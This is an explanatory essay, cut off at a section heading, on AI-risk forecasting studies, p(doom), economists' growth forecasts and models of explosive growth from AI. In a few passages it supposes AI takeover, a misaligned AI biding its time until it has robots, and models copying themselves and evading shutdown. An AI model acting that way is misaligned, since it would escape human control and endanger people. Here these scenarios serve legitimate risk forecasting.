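The 2023 study grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Specialists in AI and other dangers debated superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance of it causing a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so their short-term forecasts couldn't explain why they disagreed about extinction.

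Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the case for worry. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read, argued online and met in pairs by video. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

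By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median p(doom) had moved only from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Risk Analysis.

These figures cover only existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A comfortable life under AI's permanent control would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% because they had come to think a takeover that left people alive was more likely. The study therefore can't show how growth forecasts relate to fears of gradual disempowerment.

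### How far apart the growth forecasts were

The participants also estimated the chance of "transformative" growth by 2070, defined as at least one year in which world output, after inflation, was more than 15% above its previous yearly high. Using the previous high excludes recoveries from deep recessions. They then gave their p(doom) assuming that such a year would happen.

| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptics |
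|---|---|---|
| Chance of a year of growth above 15% by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| P(doom) by 2100 with such growth | 26% | 0.5% |
| P(doom) by 2100 without it | 19.75% | 0.1% |

The groups' growth forecasts didn't overlap. The lowest forecast from a concerned participant was 15%, and the highest from a sceptic was 11.2%. Across all 22 people, the correlation between growth forecasts and p(doom) was 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

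Much of this correlation probably comes from how the researchers chose participants, so it is weaker evidence that growth forecasts drive p(doom) than it first appears. The researchers recruited people from two extremes, one group low on both measures and the other high on both. Combining the groups would produce a high correlation even if growth forecasts had nothing to do with p(doom) within either group.

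Differences in general outlook could explain the clusters. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which is a reason to doubt both a year of 15% growth and human extinction. The concerned participants thought past growth rates were a poor guide to a world with smarter-than-human AI, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A person's growth forecast and p(doom) could therefore rise or fall together without either causing the other.

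The sceptics' median chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. But the sceptics thought many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might not use the AI it had. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The sceptics' view is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Acemoglu's in 2024. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

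### What happens if a sceptic accepts the growth forecast

Suppose a sceptic comes to agree with the concerned group that transformative growth is 43% likely, but keeps the sceptics' views about how dangerous each kind of world would be. Weighting the sceptics' two conditional estimates by the new forecast gives

0.43 × 0.5% + 0.57 × 0.1% = 0.27%

The sceptic now thinks transformative growth is more than 20 times as likely as before, but p(doom) has risen only from 0.11% to 0.27%. Even complete certainty about growth would raise it only to 0.5%. The same calculation works for every combination of the two groups' views:

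| | With the sceptics' conditional estimates | With the concerned group's conditional estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is 2% likely | 0.11% | 19.9% |
| Growth is 43% likely | 0.27% | 22.4% |

Changing the growth forecast moves p(doom) by less than three percentage points in either column, compared with about 20 points in either row when the conditional estimates change. Accepting the higher forecast more than doubles the sceptic's estimate, which matters if even a small chance of extinction is worth a lot of effort to avoid. But the concerned group's p(doom) is about 200 times the sceptics', and agreement about growth would remove very little of that gap.

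These calculations treat each group's medians as though one person had given them all. The concerned group's figures combine to 22.4%, whereas its median participant gave 25% at the start. Participants never gave the estimates without growth, so Rosenberg and colleagues calculated them from each person's other three answers.

A real sceptic's conditional estimates would probably change as well. She would need a reason to raise her growth forecast from 2% to 43%, such as AI progress that she had thought impossible. The same evidence might convince her that the world can change suddenly in other ways, including fatal ones. The calculation therefore isolates the effect of the growth forecast, and is a much weaker guide to what a sceptic would think after hearing a convincing argument for explosive growth.

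### Why the same boom reassures some people and alarms others

Ten participants said a year of 15% growth would raise their p(doom), eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Opinion was split within the groups as well:

| Effect of transformative growth on p(doom) | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 5 |
| Lower | 6 | 2 |
| No change | 0 | 4 |

Most of the concerned group would therefore become less worried if growth took off, even though the group's median p(doom) is higher with growth than without it. This is possible because different people can give the median answers to the two questions.

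Two concerned participants, whom the researchers call Stella and Vincent, disagreed especially sharply:

| | Stella | Vincent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative growth | 52% | 35% |
| Overall p(doom) implied by the other rows | 10% | 30% |
| P(doom) with such growth | 1% | 60% |
| P(doom) without it | 19.8% | 13.9% |

Vincent reasons much like Ruth, the hypothetical pessimist, and Stella reasons much like Karl, the hypothetical optimist about growth. At the start, Vincent is three times as worried as Stella. If growth takes off, Vincent becomes 60 times as worried. If it doesn't, Stella becomes more worried than Vincent.

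Vincent suspected that "economically useful AI and world-dooming AI have a lot in common", so a boom would be evidence that dangerous AI existed. But Vincent also thought companies would be slow to adopt AI, so growth might stay gradual even as AI became very dangerous. That helps explain why Vincent still gave a considerable chance of catastrophe without a boom.

The study's definition of growth excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella reasoned that growth of 15% would mean humanity had learned to control extremely productive AI. For a catastrophe to follow, developers would probably have to build a still more powerful system that their existing methods couldn't control, and the earlier AI systems would have to be unable to help. Stella considered other routes, such as a war that turned the original systems against people, but found them contrived.

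Stella's argument is reasonable given that rule, but it applies only to growth under human control. If AI seized control and then raised output by 50% a year, its production wouldn't count, so the study could classify that world as one without transformative growth. Growiec and Prettner argue that a true growth explosion requires AI to take over the decisions, so the growth they have in mind might never satisfy the rule. Some participants may also have paid less attention to the rule than Stella did. If so, participants disagree about whether growth is a good sign partly because they count different things as growth.

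Xander, another concerned participant, would become less worried for a different reason. Xander took a year of 15% growth to mean that AI far more capable than people almost certainly existed and had not killed everyone within that year, and so would lower p(doom) from 35% to "maybe 25%". Surviving that year would do little to reassure somebody who expects a misaligned AI to wait until it has enough robots. Even at 25%, Xander would still be very worried in a world that most economists would regard as a spectacular success.

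The sceptics' reasons were just as varied. Ash's p(doom) would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and Dean's would fall from 1% to 0.7%. Flint found it "really tough" to see the link, believing that extinction would come from major misalignment rather than from growth, but allowed that rapid growth could be a sign that AI had a lot of influence before people had developed adequate controls. Hank thought a boom might mean the whole world was sharing technology developed by AI, which could make society more vulnerable to AI disruption.

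Most participants seem to have treated growth as evidence about what else would be true in a world with that much growth. A government can't learn from their answers whether deliberately speeding up growth would make catastrophe more or less likely.

### An informative question that would widen disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues measured how useful each question would be by its "value of information", which is how much a person expects to change their p(doom) once they know the answer. This depends on how likely each answer is and how much it would change their p(doom). A question has no value if no answer would change the person's p(doom), and usually has little value if only a very unlikely answer would.

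Let c be the event in question and p the person's current p(doom). Then

value of information = P(c) × D(P(doom | c), p) + P(not c) × D(P(doom | not c), p)

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far a new probability q is from the old one. The researchers used logarithms because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. They then compared each score with the best possible one, which would come from an oracle that revealed for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

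In one example, Alice has a p(doom) of 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her p(doom) will rise to 28% if this happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. That question would be about 2% as valuable to her as the oracle, and it would have ranked among the better questions for the concerned group.

The growth question was worth 8.9% as much as the oracle to the median concerned participant. The next most valuable question, whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their own p(doom) by 2030, was worth 2.4%. Growth stayed ahead of almost every other question when the researchers repeatedly resampled the 11 participants, so its rank probably didn't depend on who happened to take part. The comparison favors the growth question a little, however, because it covers the years up to 2070,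 which should reveal more than the years up to 2030 covered by the other questions.

A score of 8.9% also seems high for a group whose median p(doom) is 26% with growth and 19.75% without it. Putting those medians into the formula as though they belonged to one person gives a score of about 0.5%. The individual scores are much higher because people like Stella and Vincent expect to change their minds a great deal, but in opposite directions, so most of the change doesn't show up in the medians.

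The median sceptic's score was 0.02%. The answer to the growth question would therefore matter a lot to the concerned participants but hardly at all to the sceptics, and it would probably increase the disagreement between them. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant (121 pairs) and found that learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 5% on their logarithmic measure.

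Comparing Stella's answers with those of a typical sceptic helps to explain how this can happen. The sceptic's p(doom) is about 0.1%, and they think transformative growth is 2% likely. Combining the two growth forecasts by the researchers' method (the geometric mean of their odds) gives transformative growth a probability of about 13%, so growth probably won't take off. If it doesn't, Stella's p(doom) rises from 10% to 19.8%, while the sceptic's stays close to 0.1%. The expected gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to about 17. Decades of ordinary growth would make Stella more worried, even though they might seem to prove the sceptics right.

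The answer to a question about dangerous abilities would reduce disagreement more, by about 5% for the median pair. The question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Nearly everyone agreed that this would be a bad sign. The sceptics thought it only 1% likely, but their median p(doom) would rise tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. If it didn't, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to about 23%.

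### Would ordinary growth change anyone's mind?

The participants also considered whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The concerned group thought this 25% likely and the sceptics 10%. Each group's median p(doom) was the same whether or not growth reached that level, at 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

Many participants thought growth of 4% could easily come from something other than AI. One noted that the US economy had grown that fast for several years in the late 1990s. Another thought large gains from AI could be a good sign, because they would suggest AI was aligned enough to be useful, or a bad sign, because they would show it was more capable. These forecasters would presumably learn even less from a single strong quarter, like the third quarter of 2026.

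Participants spent at most ten minutes on this question, compared with about an hour on the question about 15% growth, and quick answers could be very unreliable. For example, the concerned group's median p(doom) if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first, was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Still, it's quite plausible that an ordinary boom wouldn't affect p(doom), since people with very different views of AI could all expect one.

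Some advances in AI would also have made little difference. If AI had solved one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics, the sceptics' median p(doom) would have risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's would have fallen from 23.75% to 20%. AI has since solved several famous open problems. Going by these answers, such news should not have changed most people's p(doom) much, and might have slightly reassured the concerned group.

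People may be poor judges of how they would react, though. The concerned participants often didn't expect new AI policies to change their p(doom) much. Yet six of them lowered their estimates during the study, and three of those six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. If people can misjudge their reaction to policy, they could also be wrong about how they would react to an economic boom.

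### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

The 2026 study by Karger and colleagues separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy much more carefully. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents considered three possible levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can also do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or even days, and runs robots that can help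 in any home or factory. All three scenarios assume that AI does this work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but they don't specify how widely it is used.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. The superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance and the public gave it 18.1%. All three groups answered before most of the AI progress of 2026, so they might well give rapid progress a higher chance now.

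Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were higher than their overall forecasts, but far below anything that researchers call explosive:

| Median forecast of annual US growth, 2045–2049 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | Typical range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
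| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Respondents thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below the lower figure in the range and a 10% chance of exceeding the upper one. Even the AI experts' upper figure is well below 15%, though it is an average over five years in one country. In the 2023 study, a single year of very fast growth in a period of almost five decades was enough to meet the condition, but it had to be growth for the world as a whole.

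In the rapid scenario, economists also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. These changes would be large, but Karger and colleagues note that they have precedents. For instance, participation was similar before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

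Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, so those who answered may not be typical. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results, but it can't correct for every way that people willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI differ from other experts.

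Karger and colleagues found that long-run forecasts differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts Cunningham (2025), who attributed the differences to expected AI progress. An example shows how the expected effects could matter more than the expected progress. Suppose two economists both expect 3.5% growth if AI progress is rapid and 2.5% otherwise. If one thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and the other 40%, their average forecasts are 2.6% and 2.9%. Now suppose both think rapid progress is 14% likely, but one expects it to bring 3.5% growth and the other 20%. Their average forecasts are then 2.6% and 5%.

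The 2023 participants followed a similar pattern. Both groups expected very capable AI this century but gave very different chances of transformative growth. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% nearly two decades later.

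### What the 2026 forecasts can say about catastrophe

Karger and colleagues didn't ask for p(doom), so their results can't show whether people who forecast high growth are more or less afraid of AI. The results do show why a low growth forecast is a poor basis for guessing someone's p(doom).

Suppose two economists both forecast growth of 2.5%, and both think the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 10% if AI progress is rapid and 1% otherwise. The first thinks rapid progress is only 5% likely. The second thinks it is 60% likely, but expects regulation and people's habits to keep AI from changing the economy much. The first economist's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then about 1.5% and the second's is 6.4%, even though their growth forecasts are the same.

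The low end of a person's growth forecast gives weak evidence about how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who gives a 20% chance of human extinction can still forecast median growth of 5%, because the median is only the middle of the outcomes they consider possible. But their 10th percentile, the rate they think growth has a 10% chance of falling below, should be terrible if they think economic collapse is more than 10% likely. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median answer for the 10th percentile was growth of 2.3%. At least half of them must therefore have thought a collapse less than 10% likely by the late 2040s, or have answered as though it would not happen. The second explanation is quite plausible, since people asked to forecast GDP may assume there will still be an economy to measure. Even a careful answer would not reflect the risk that humans permanently lose control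 while output keeps growing.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of major AI risks, the median expert, also assuming rapid AI progress, gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The two surveys may have defined rapid progress differently, and neither shows how one person would answer both sets of questions. But their results suggest that many experts could expect a fairly normal economy in most futures and a catastrophe in about one in twenty. How optimistic such experts sound might therefore depend on whether they are discussing jobs or extinction.

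The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same computer scientists, economists, and people who work in AI companies and policy every month for three years. It could therefore show whether people who raise their growth forecasts also change their p(doom), and in which direction. The institute could also ask panelists for their p(doom) in each of the three AI scenarios. If their answers depended on the scenario but not on how much growth they expected within it, growth would matter to them mainly as a sign of how capable AI had become.

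## Whether automating work would make growth explosive

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists forecast US growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI progress is rapid. But many standard growth models give more than 30% a year once AI can do nearly all human work. Two mechanisms produce that result. Companies could use what AI workers produce to build more AI workers, and AI could automate research, so that better technology makes further improvements easier. How much either mechanism would speed up growth depends mostly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much work would still need people.

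### Workers that companies can build

In Growiec and Prettner's account, a shortage of people limits output no matter how many machines there are. An economy that could build its own workers would escape that shortage.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how cheap those workers would have to be. They hold technology at its current level and assume

output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

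where A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, human or artificial, and K is all other capital, such as buildings and machines. Doubling both L and K doubles output. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people reinvest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing to match a human brain costs about $15,000. In that case, reinvesting 20% of output is enough, which is in line with what Western countries have saved in the past.

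Growth in this model depends heavily on what AI workers cost. If they cost ten times as much, they bring only a fifth of the growth, because 10^0.7 is about 5. At $150,000 each, growth would be about 6%, before accounting for machines wearing out. A cost that high is plausible, since some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher and the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. An industrial robot can cost about $100,000. But computing prices were halving roughly every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and at that pace the cost would fall tenfold in just over eight years.

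Extra AI workers would also have to make things that people want. A country whose population doubles can build and fill twice as many ordinary houses, but AI workers would be producing for the same number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the richest residents of most countries already consume vastly more than the average. Bringing everyone up to their level would multiply output without any new products, if there were enough resources.

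### When research speeds itself up

Machines that build machines could make growth very fast but steady. Growth could keep accelerating if AI also did the research. The usual equation is

growth rate of technology = constant × A^(−b) × S^a

where S is research effort. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, twice the effort brings progress twice as fast, and a is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves and the easy ideas run out.

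Suppose AI does the research, and better technology allows proportionally more of it, so that S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives

growth rate of technology = constant × A^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If they are equal, growth is constant. If b is greater, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

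For the economy as a whole, b seems to be much greater. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a = 1 and b = 3. With these values, doubling technology makes each unit of research effort an eighth as productive. If effort doubles too, growth still falls to a quarter of its earlier rate. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that a/b is about 0.32, almost the same ratio. These estimates fit the past 80 years, when the number of researchers grew exponentially but income per person kept growing at a constant rate.

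Automated research therefore probably wouldn't cause an economy-wide explosion by itself. But research effort could rise faster than technology does, because a growing economy also has more machines and AI workers to put into research. Erdil and Besiroglu combine the two mechanisms and find that growth accelerates if

a/b + β > 1

where β measures how much output rises when people build more of everything they can build. While human workers are essential, doubling the machines raises output by only about 23%. That makes β about 0.3 and the sum 0.62, so growth doesn't accelerate. If AI replaces the workers, doubling the machines and the AI together could double output. Then β is 1, the sum is 1.32, and growth keeps getting faster.

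Davidson thinks something like this has happened once before. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The world's annual growth rate took more than 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only about 500 more to reach 3%. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, which broke the loop. AI could restore it if more output were used to build more AI systems, which then produced more ideas.

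As evidence for this history, Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions isolated from each other since about 10,000 BCE and found that those with more people at the start had more advanced technology in 1500. But five cases is a small sample, and Eurasia may have done best because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. Most research on very long-run growth instead describes a single jump around the industrial revolution, and data from ancient economies are too uncertain to settle which description is right. If there was a single jump, history still shows that growth can change dramatically, but it gives less reason to expect another such change soon.

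a/b may be much higher for AI software than for the whole economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which implies that a exceeds b. If so, the first systems that could fully automate AI development might create far better ones within months, even without more computing power.

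If a = 1 and b = 0.8, each doubling of software quality takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, which is impossible. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the acceleration would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the time needed to produce each new generation of AI.

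The estimate also measures research effort by the number of human researchers, even though those researchers had far more computing power each year. If much of their progress came from the extra chips, AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would progress more slowly than the estimate implies.

### What happens when half of all tasks become free

Many economists doubt these forecasts mainly because of bottlenecks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

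Suppose a bakery spends half its money on baking and half on delivery, every loaf needs one delivery, and baking becomes free. The bakery can then sell more only by delivering more. It can double its sales by turning all its bakers into drivers, but if they can't drive, sales don't rise at all.

Most businesses have some flexibility. This one could bake larger loaves and deliver them less often, for example. Economists measure such flexibility by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0 means that a business must use its tasks in fixed proportions. At 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for almost none of another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and each task accounts for half of costs,

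output = 1 / (½ ÷ X + ½ ÷ Z)

where X is the amount of baking, Z is the amount of delivery, and both start at 1. When baking becomes free, X can be as large as anyone likes. The first term shrinks to nothing and output becomes 2Z. If everyone moves to delivery, Z doubles to 2 and output reaches 4. No further amount of baking can raise it above that.

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy in which half of all tasks, measured by cost, become free:

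| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers and equipment move to the other tasks | Output if they don't move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2 times | No change |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti's best-known examples assume that workers and capital don't move to other tasks when their own are automated. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making it free would raise GDP by about 2%. Cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy by cost. If AI did all of it for free, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3. With the same elasticity, GDP would rise by about 78% if all the workers and capital released from cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks. The true figure is probably somewhere between,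 because a lawyer could retrain as a nurse only slowly, and capital such as an office building can't be moved to nursing.

The elasticity matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 and doubt that values below about a third are plausible, whereas Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. But the higher estimates measure how easily firms replace workers with machines, while the table depends on how easily firms can replace one task with another. Jones and Tonetti explain that these differ once firms can automate tasks. A bakery may easily replace a baker with an oven and still be unable to replace delivery with baking. Evidence that machines can replace workers is therefore not good evidence that bottlenecks are mild.

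Automating half of all tasks so that they cost nothing raises output once, and growth then returns to normal unless people automate more tasks. If output rises fourfold, growth averages about 15% a year when the rise takes ten years, but only about 3.5% when it takes 40. Erdil and Besiroglu show that automating 90% of tasks in this way would raise output a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Growth would average 30% a year only if that rise happened within about 17 years.

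For explosive growth to continue, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks too. Jones and Tonetti describe 2019 work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who concluded that bottlenecks might restrain growth, but that it could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually falls to 0.5% a year, their estimate of how fast people get better at those tasks. They suggest that such tasks might include running a kindergarten class and helping someone with dementia through a confused night.

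In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Jones also suggests that electricity, computers and other great inventions may have kept growth from falling below 2%. AI could be the next invention to do that. This record is strong evidence about machines that do some of the work, but much weaker evidence about machines that could do all of it, because no country has ever had them.

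### From six years to never

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future in two ways. In the first, machines keep improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

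The dates in the fast simulation are hard to take literally, because it starts with growth of 4.2%, twice the actual American rate. The slow simulation depends heavily on how much automation has already happened. To measure that, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated advantage for business as a whole falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

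A much faster explosion is possible if AI automates software research all at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that help each other, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. The extra output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of work elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

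The six years are counted from the point when AI has fully automated software research, not from today, and Jones and Tonetti dispute how fast automation would proceed after that. But Davidson and colleagues show that a small group of companies could start the process before the whole economy is automated, while most workers are still doing their usual jobs.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for early signs of a growth explosion, such as capital earning a growing share of income, and concluded in 2021 that one wasn't near. Jones and Tonetti's figures for American business put capital's share at 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. It's hard to tell whether the recent rise is a warning, because in their model's slow simulation capital's share stays at about 36% while growth gradually accelerates. Growth also looks almost the same for 75 years whether AI eventually does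 every task or leaves a few to people.

Estimates of the probability of explosive growth vary partly because forecasters disagree about how likely advanced AI is. According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson put the chance of AI causing explosive growth this century at 10% or more in 2021. Erdil and Besiroglu report that his estimate was 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. At the time, Davidson thought human-level AI had about a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, while his colleague Ajeya Cotra said 80%. Multiplying each by 30% gives a 6% and a 24% chance of AI causing explosive growth. Recent progress makes the 20% look much too low, and someone certain that such AI is coming would use the full 30%.

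Davidson also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing 1.4% a year. Slower population growth means fewer new researchers, so without AI the same equation predicts that progress will slow. Erdil and Besiroglu were more confident of an explosion. In 2023 they gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year by the end of the century. But they warned against trusting that figure too much, because it relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

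### What AI's own research shows so far

AI systems have solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that they can find new ideas as well as apply old ones. This removes one reason for doubting that AI could automate research. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because nobody has to grow cells or build a prototype, and a computer can often check the answer. The results show that AI can add to research effort, S in the equation, but they are not much evidence about b, because solving one problem doesn't show how much harder the next will be.

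AI companies also increasingly use AI in their own research, as Davidson and colleagues note. But the share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. If AI did 90% of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast. The last few tasks to be automated therefore matter far more than the first few, and a company could accurately report that AI does most of its research long before an explosion began. METR's measured speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times for programmers, and even Kokotajlo's guess of 2, are far below tenfold.

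In *Hedging the Singularity*, Federal Reserve economist Chen (2026) describes using AI agents to write a paper about AI and share prices. From an outline of a page and a half, the agents built the theory, proved the results, analysed data and produced a mostly complete draft in about five rounds. Chen had tried something similar with a chatbot in April 2025 and found it "a highly impractical way to work", but fifteen months later considered it very reasonable.

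The agents still struggled with judgement. They missed important earlier papers and couldn't turn a good referee's report into a coherent revision without detailed guidance. They also failed to notice that a result Chen had asked them to prove was false. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may well do better. But if people must still choose the question and catch the bad assumptions, running more agents could mainly produce more drafts for economists to read.

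### Experiments, energy and law

Experiments could hold back research even if AI's judgement became excellent. Suppose half the cost of research is thinking and half is physical experiments, and AI makes the thinking free. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two, research effort could rise at most fourfold. Under Jones and Tonetti's numbers, technological progress would at first be four times as fast, but it would gradually return to its old pace as ideas got harder to find. Technology would end up about 59% more advanced than it would otherwise have been, which would be an enormous benefit but not explosive growth. Growth would become explosive only if robots ran the experiments too, or if AI kept finding ways to do without them.

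AI also can't create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out. An economy growing by 30% a year would be about 14 times as large after a decade. Even if it needed only a third as much energy per unit of output, total energy use would rise almost fivefold. People would have to build power stations and grids faster than most planning systems now allow.

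Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth is that β exceeds 0.68, so growth could still accelerate if fixed inputs such as land accounted for nearly a third of production. This assumes that other inputs can partly substitute for the scarce one. Where they can't, a much smaller shortage could be enough to prevent the acceleration. For example, a data centre can't run without electricity, however many chips it has.

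Governments could also prevent explosive growth on purpose. They could restrict the training of very large models, or require human supervision in hospitals and courts, which would make the supervisors a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that relaxed its rules would gain so much wealth and military power. They compare this to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery secret through bans. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines, blueprints and skilled workers abroad anyway, until the government gave up.

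The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Britain was trying to keep a technology from its rivals, whereas governments worried about AI might all want to slow it down. Large data centres are also harder to smuggle than blueprints. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that AI's need for so much computing makes it easier to regulate at first, but they expect this advantage to shrink as better software and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training. Regulation might therefore delay explosive growth by years without preventing it, and people could use those years to make AI safer.

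Bottlenecks don't slow the dangers of AI the way they slow growth. Jones warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may even make the dangers arrive sooner. Because production needs every essential task to go well, one slow task is enough to hold back growth, and someone who wants to do damage only has to make one task fail. An AI that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else might barely raise GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

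## What trials and firm surveys show about productivity

Growth forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up work. Researchers can measure this directly in trials that compare workers allowed to use AI with workers asked to do without it. Most of these trials have found substantial gains on individual tasks. Yet when economists asked nearly 6,000 executives about the previous three years, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity at their firms. Both findings can be right, because finishing one task faster doesn't necessarily increase sales per employee.

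### The first trials

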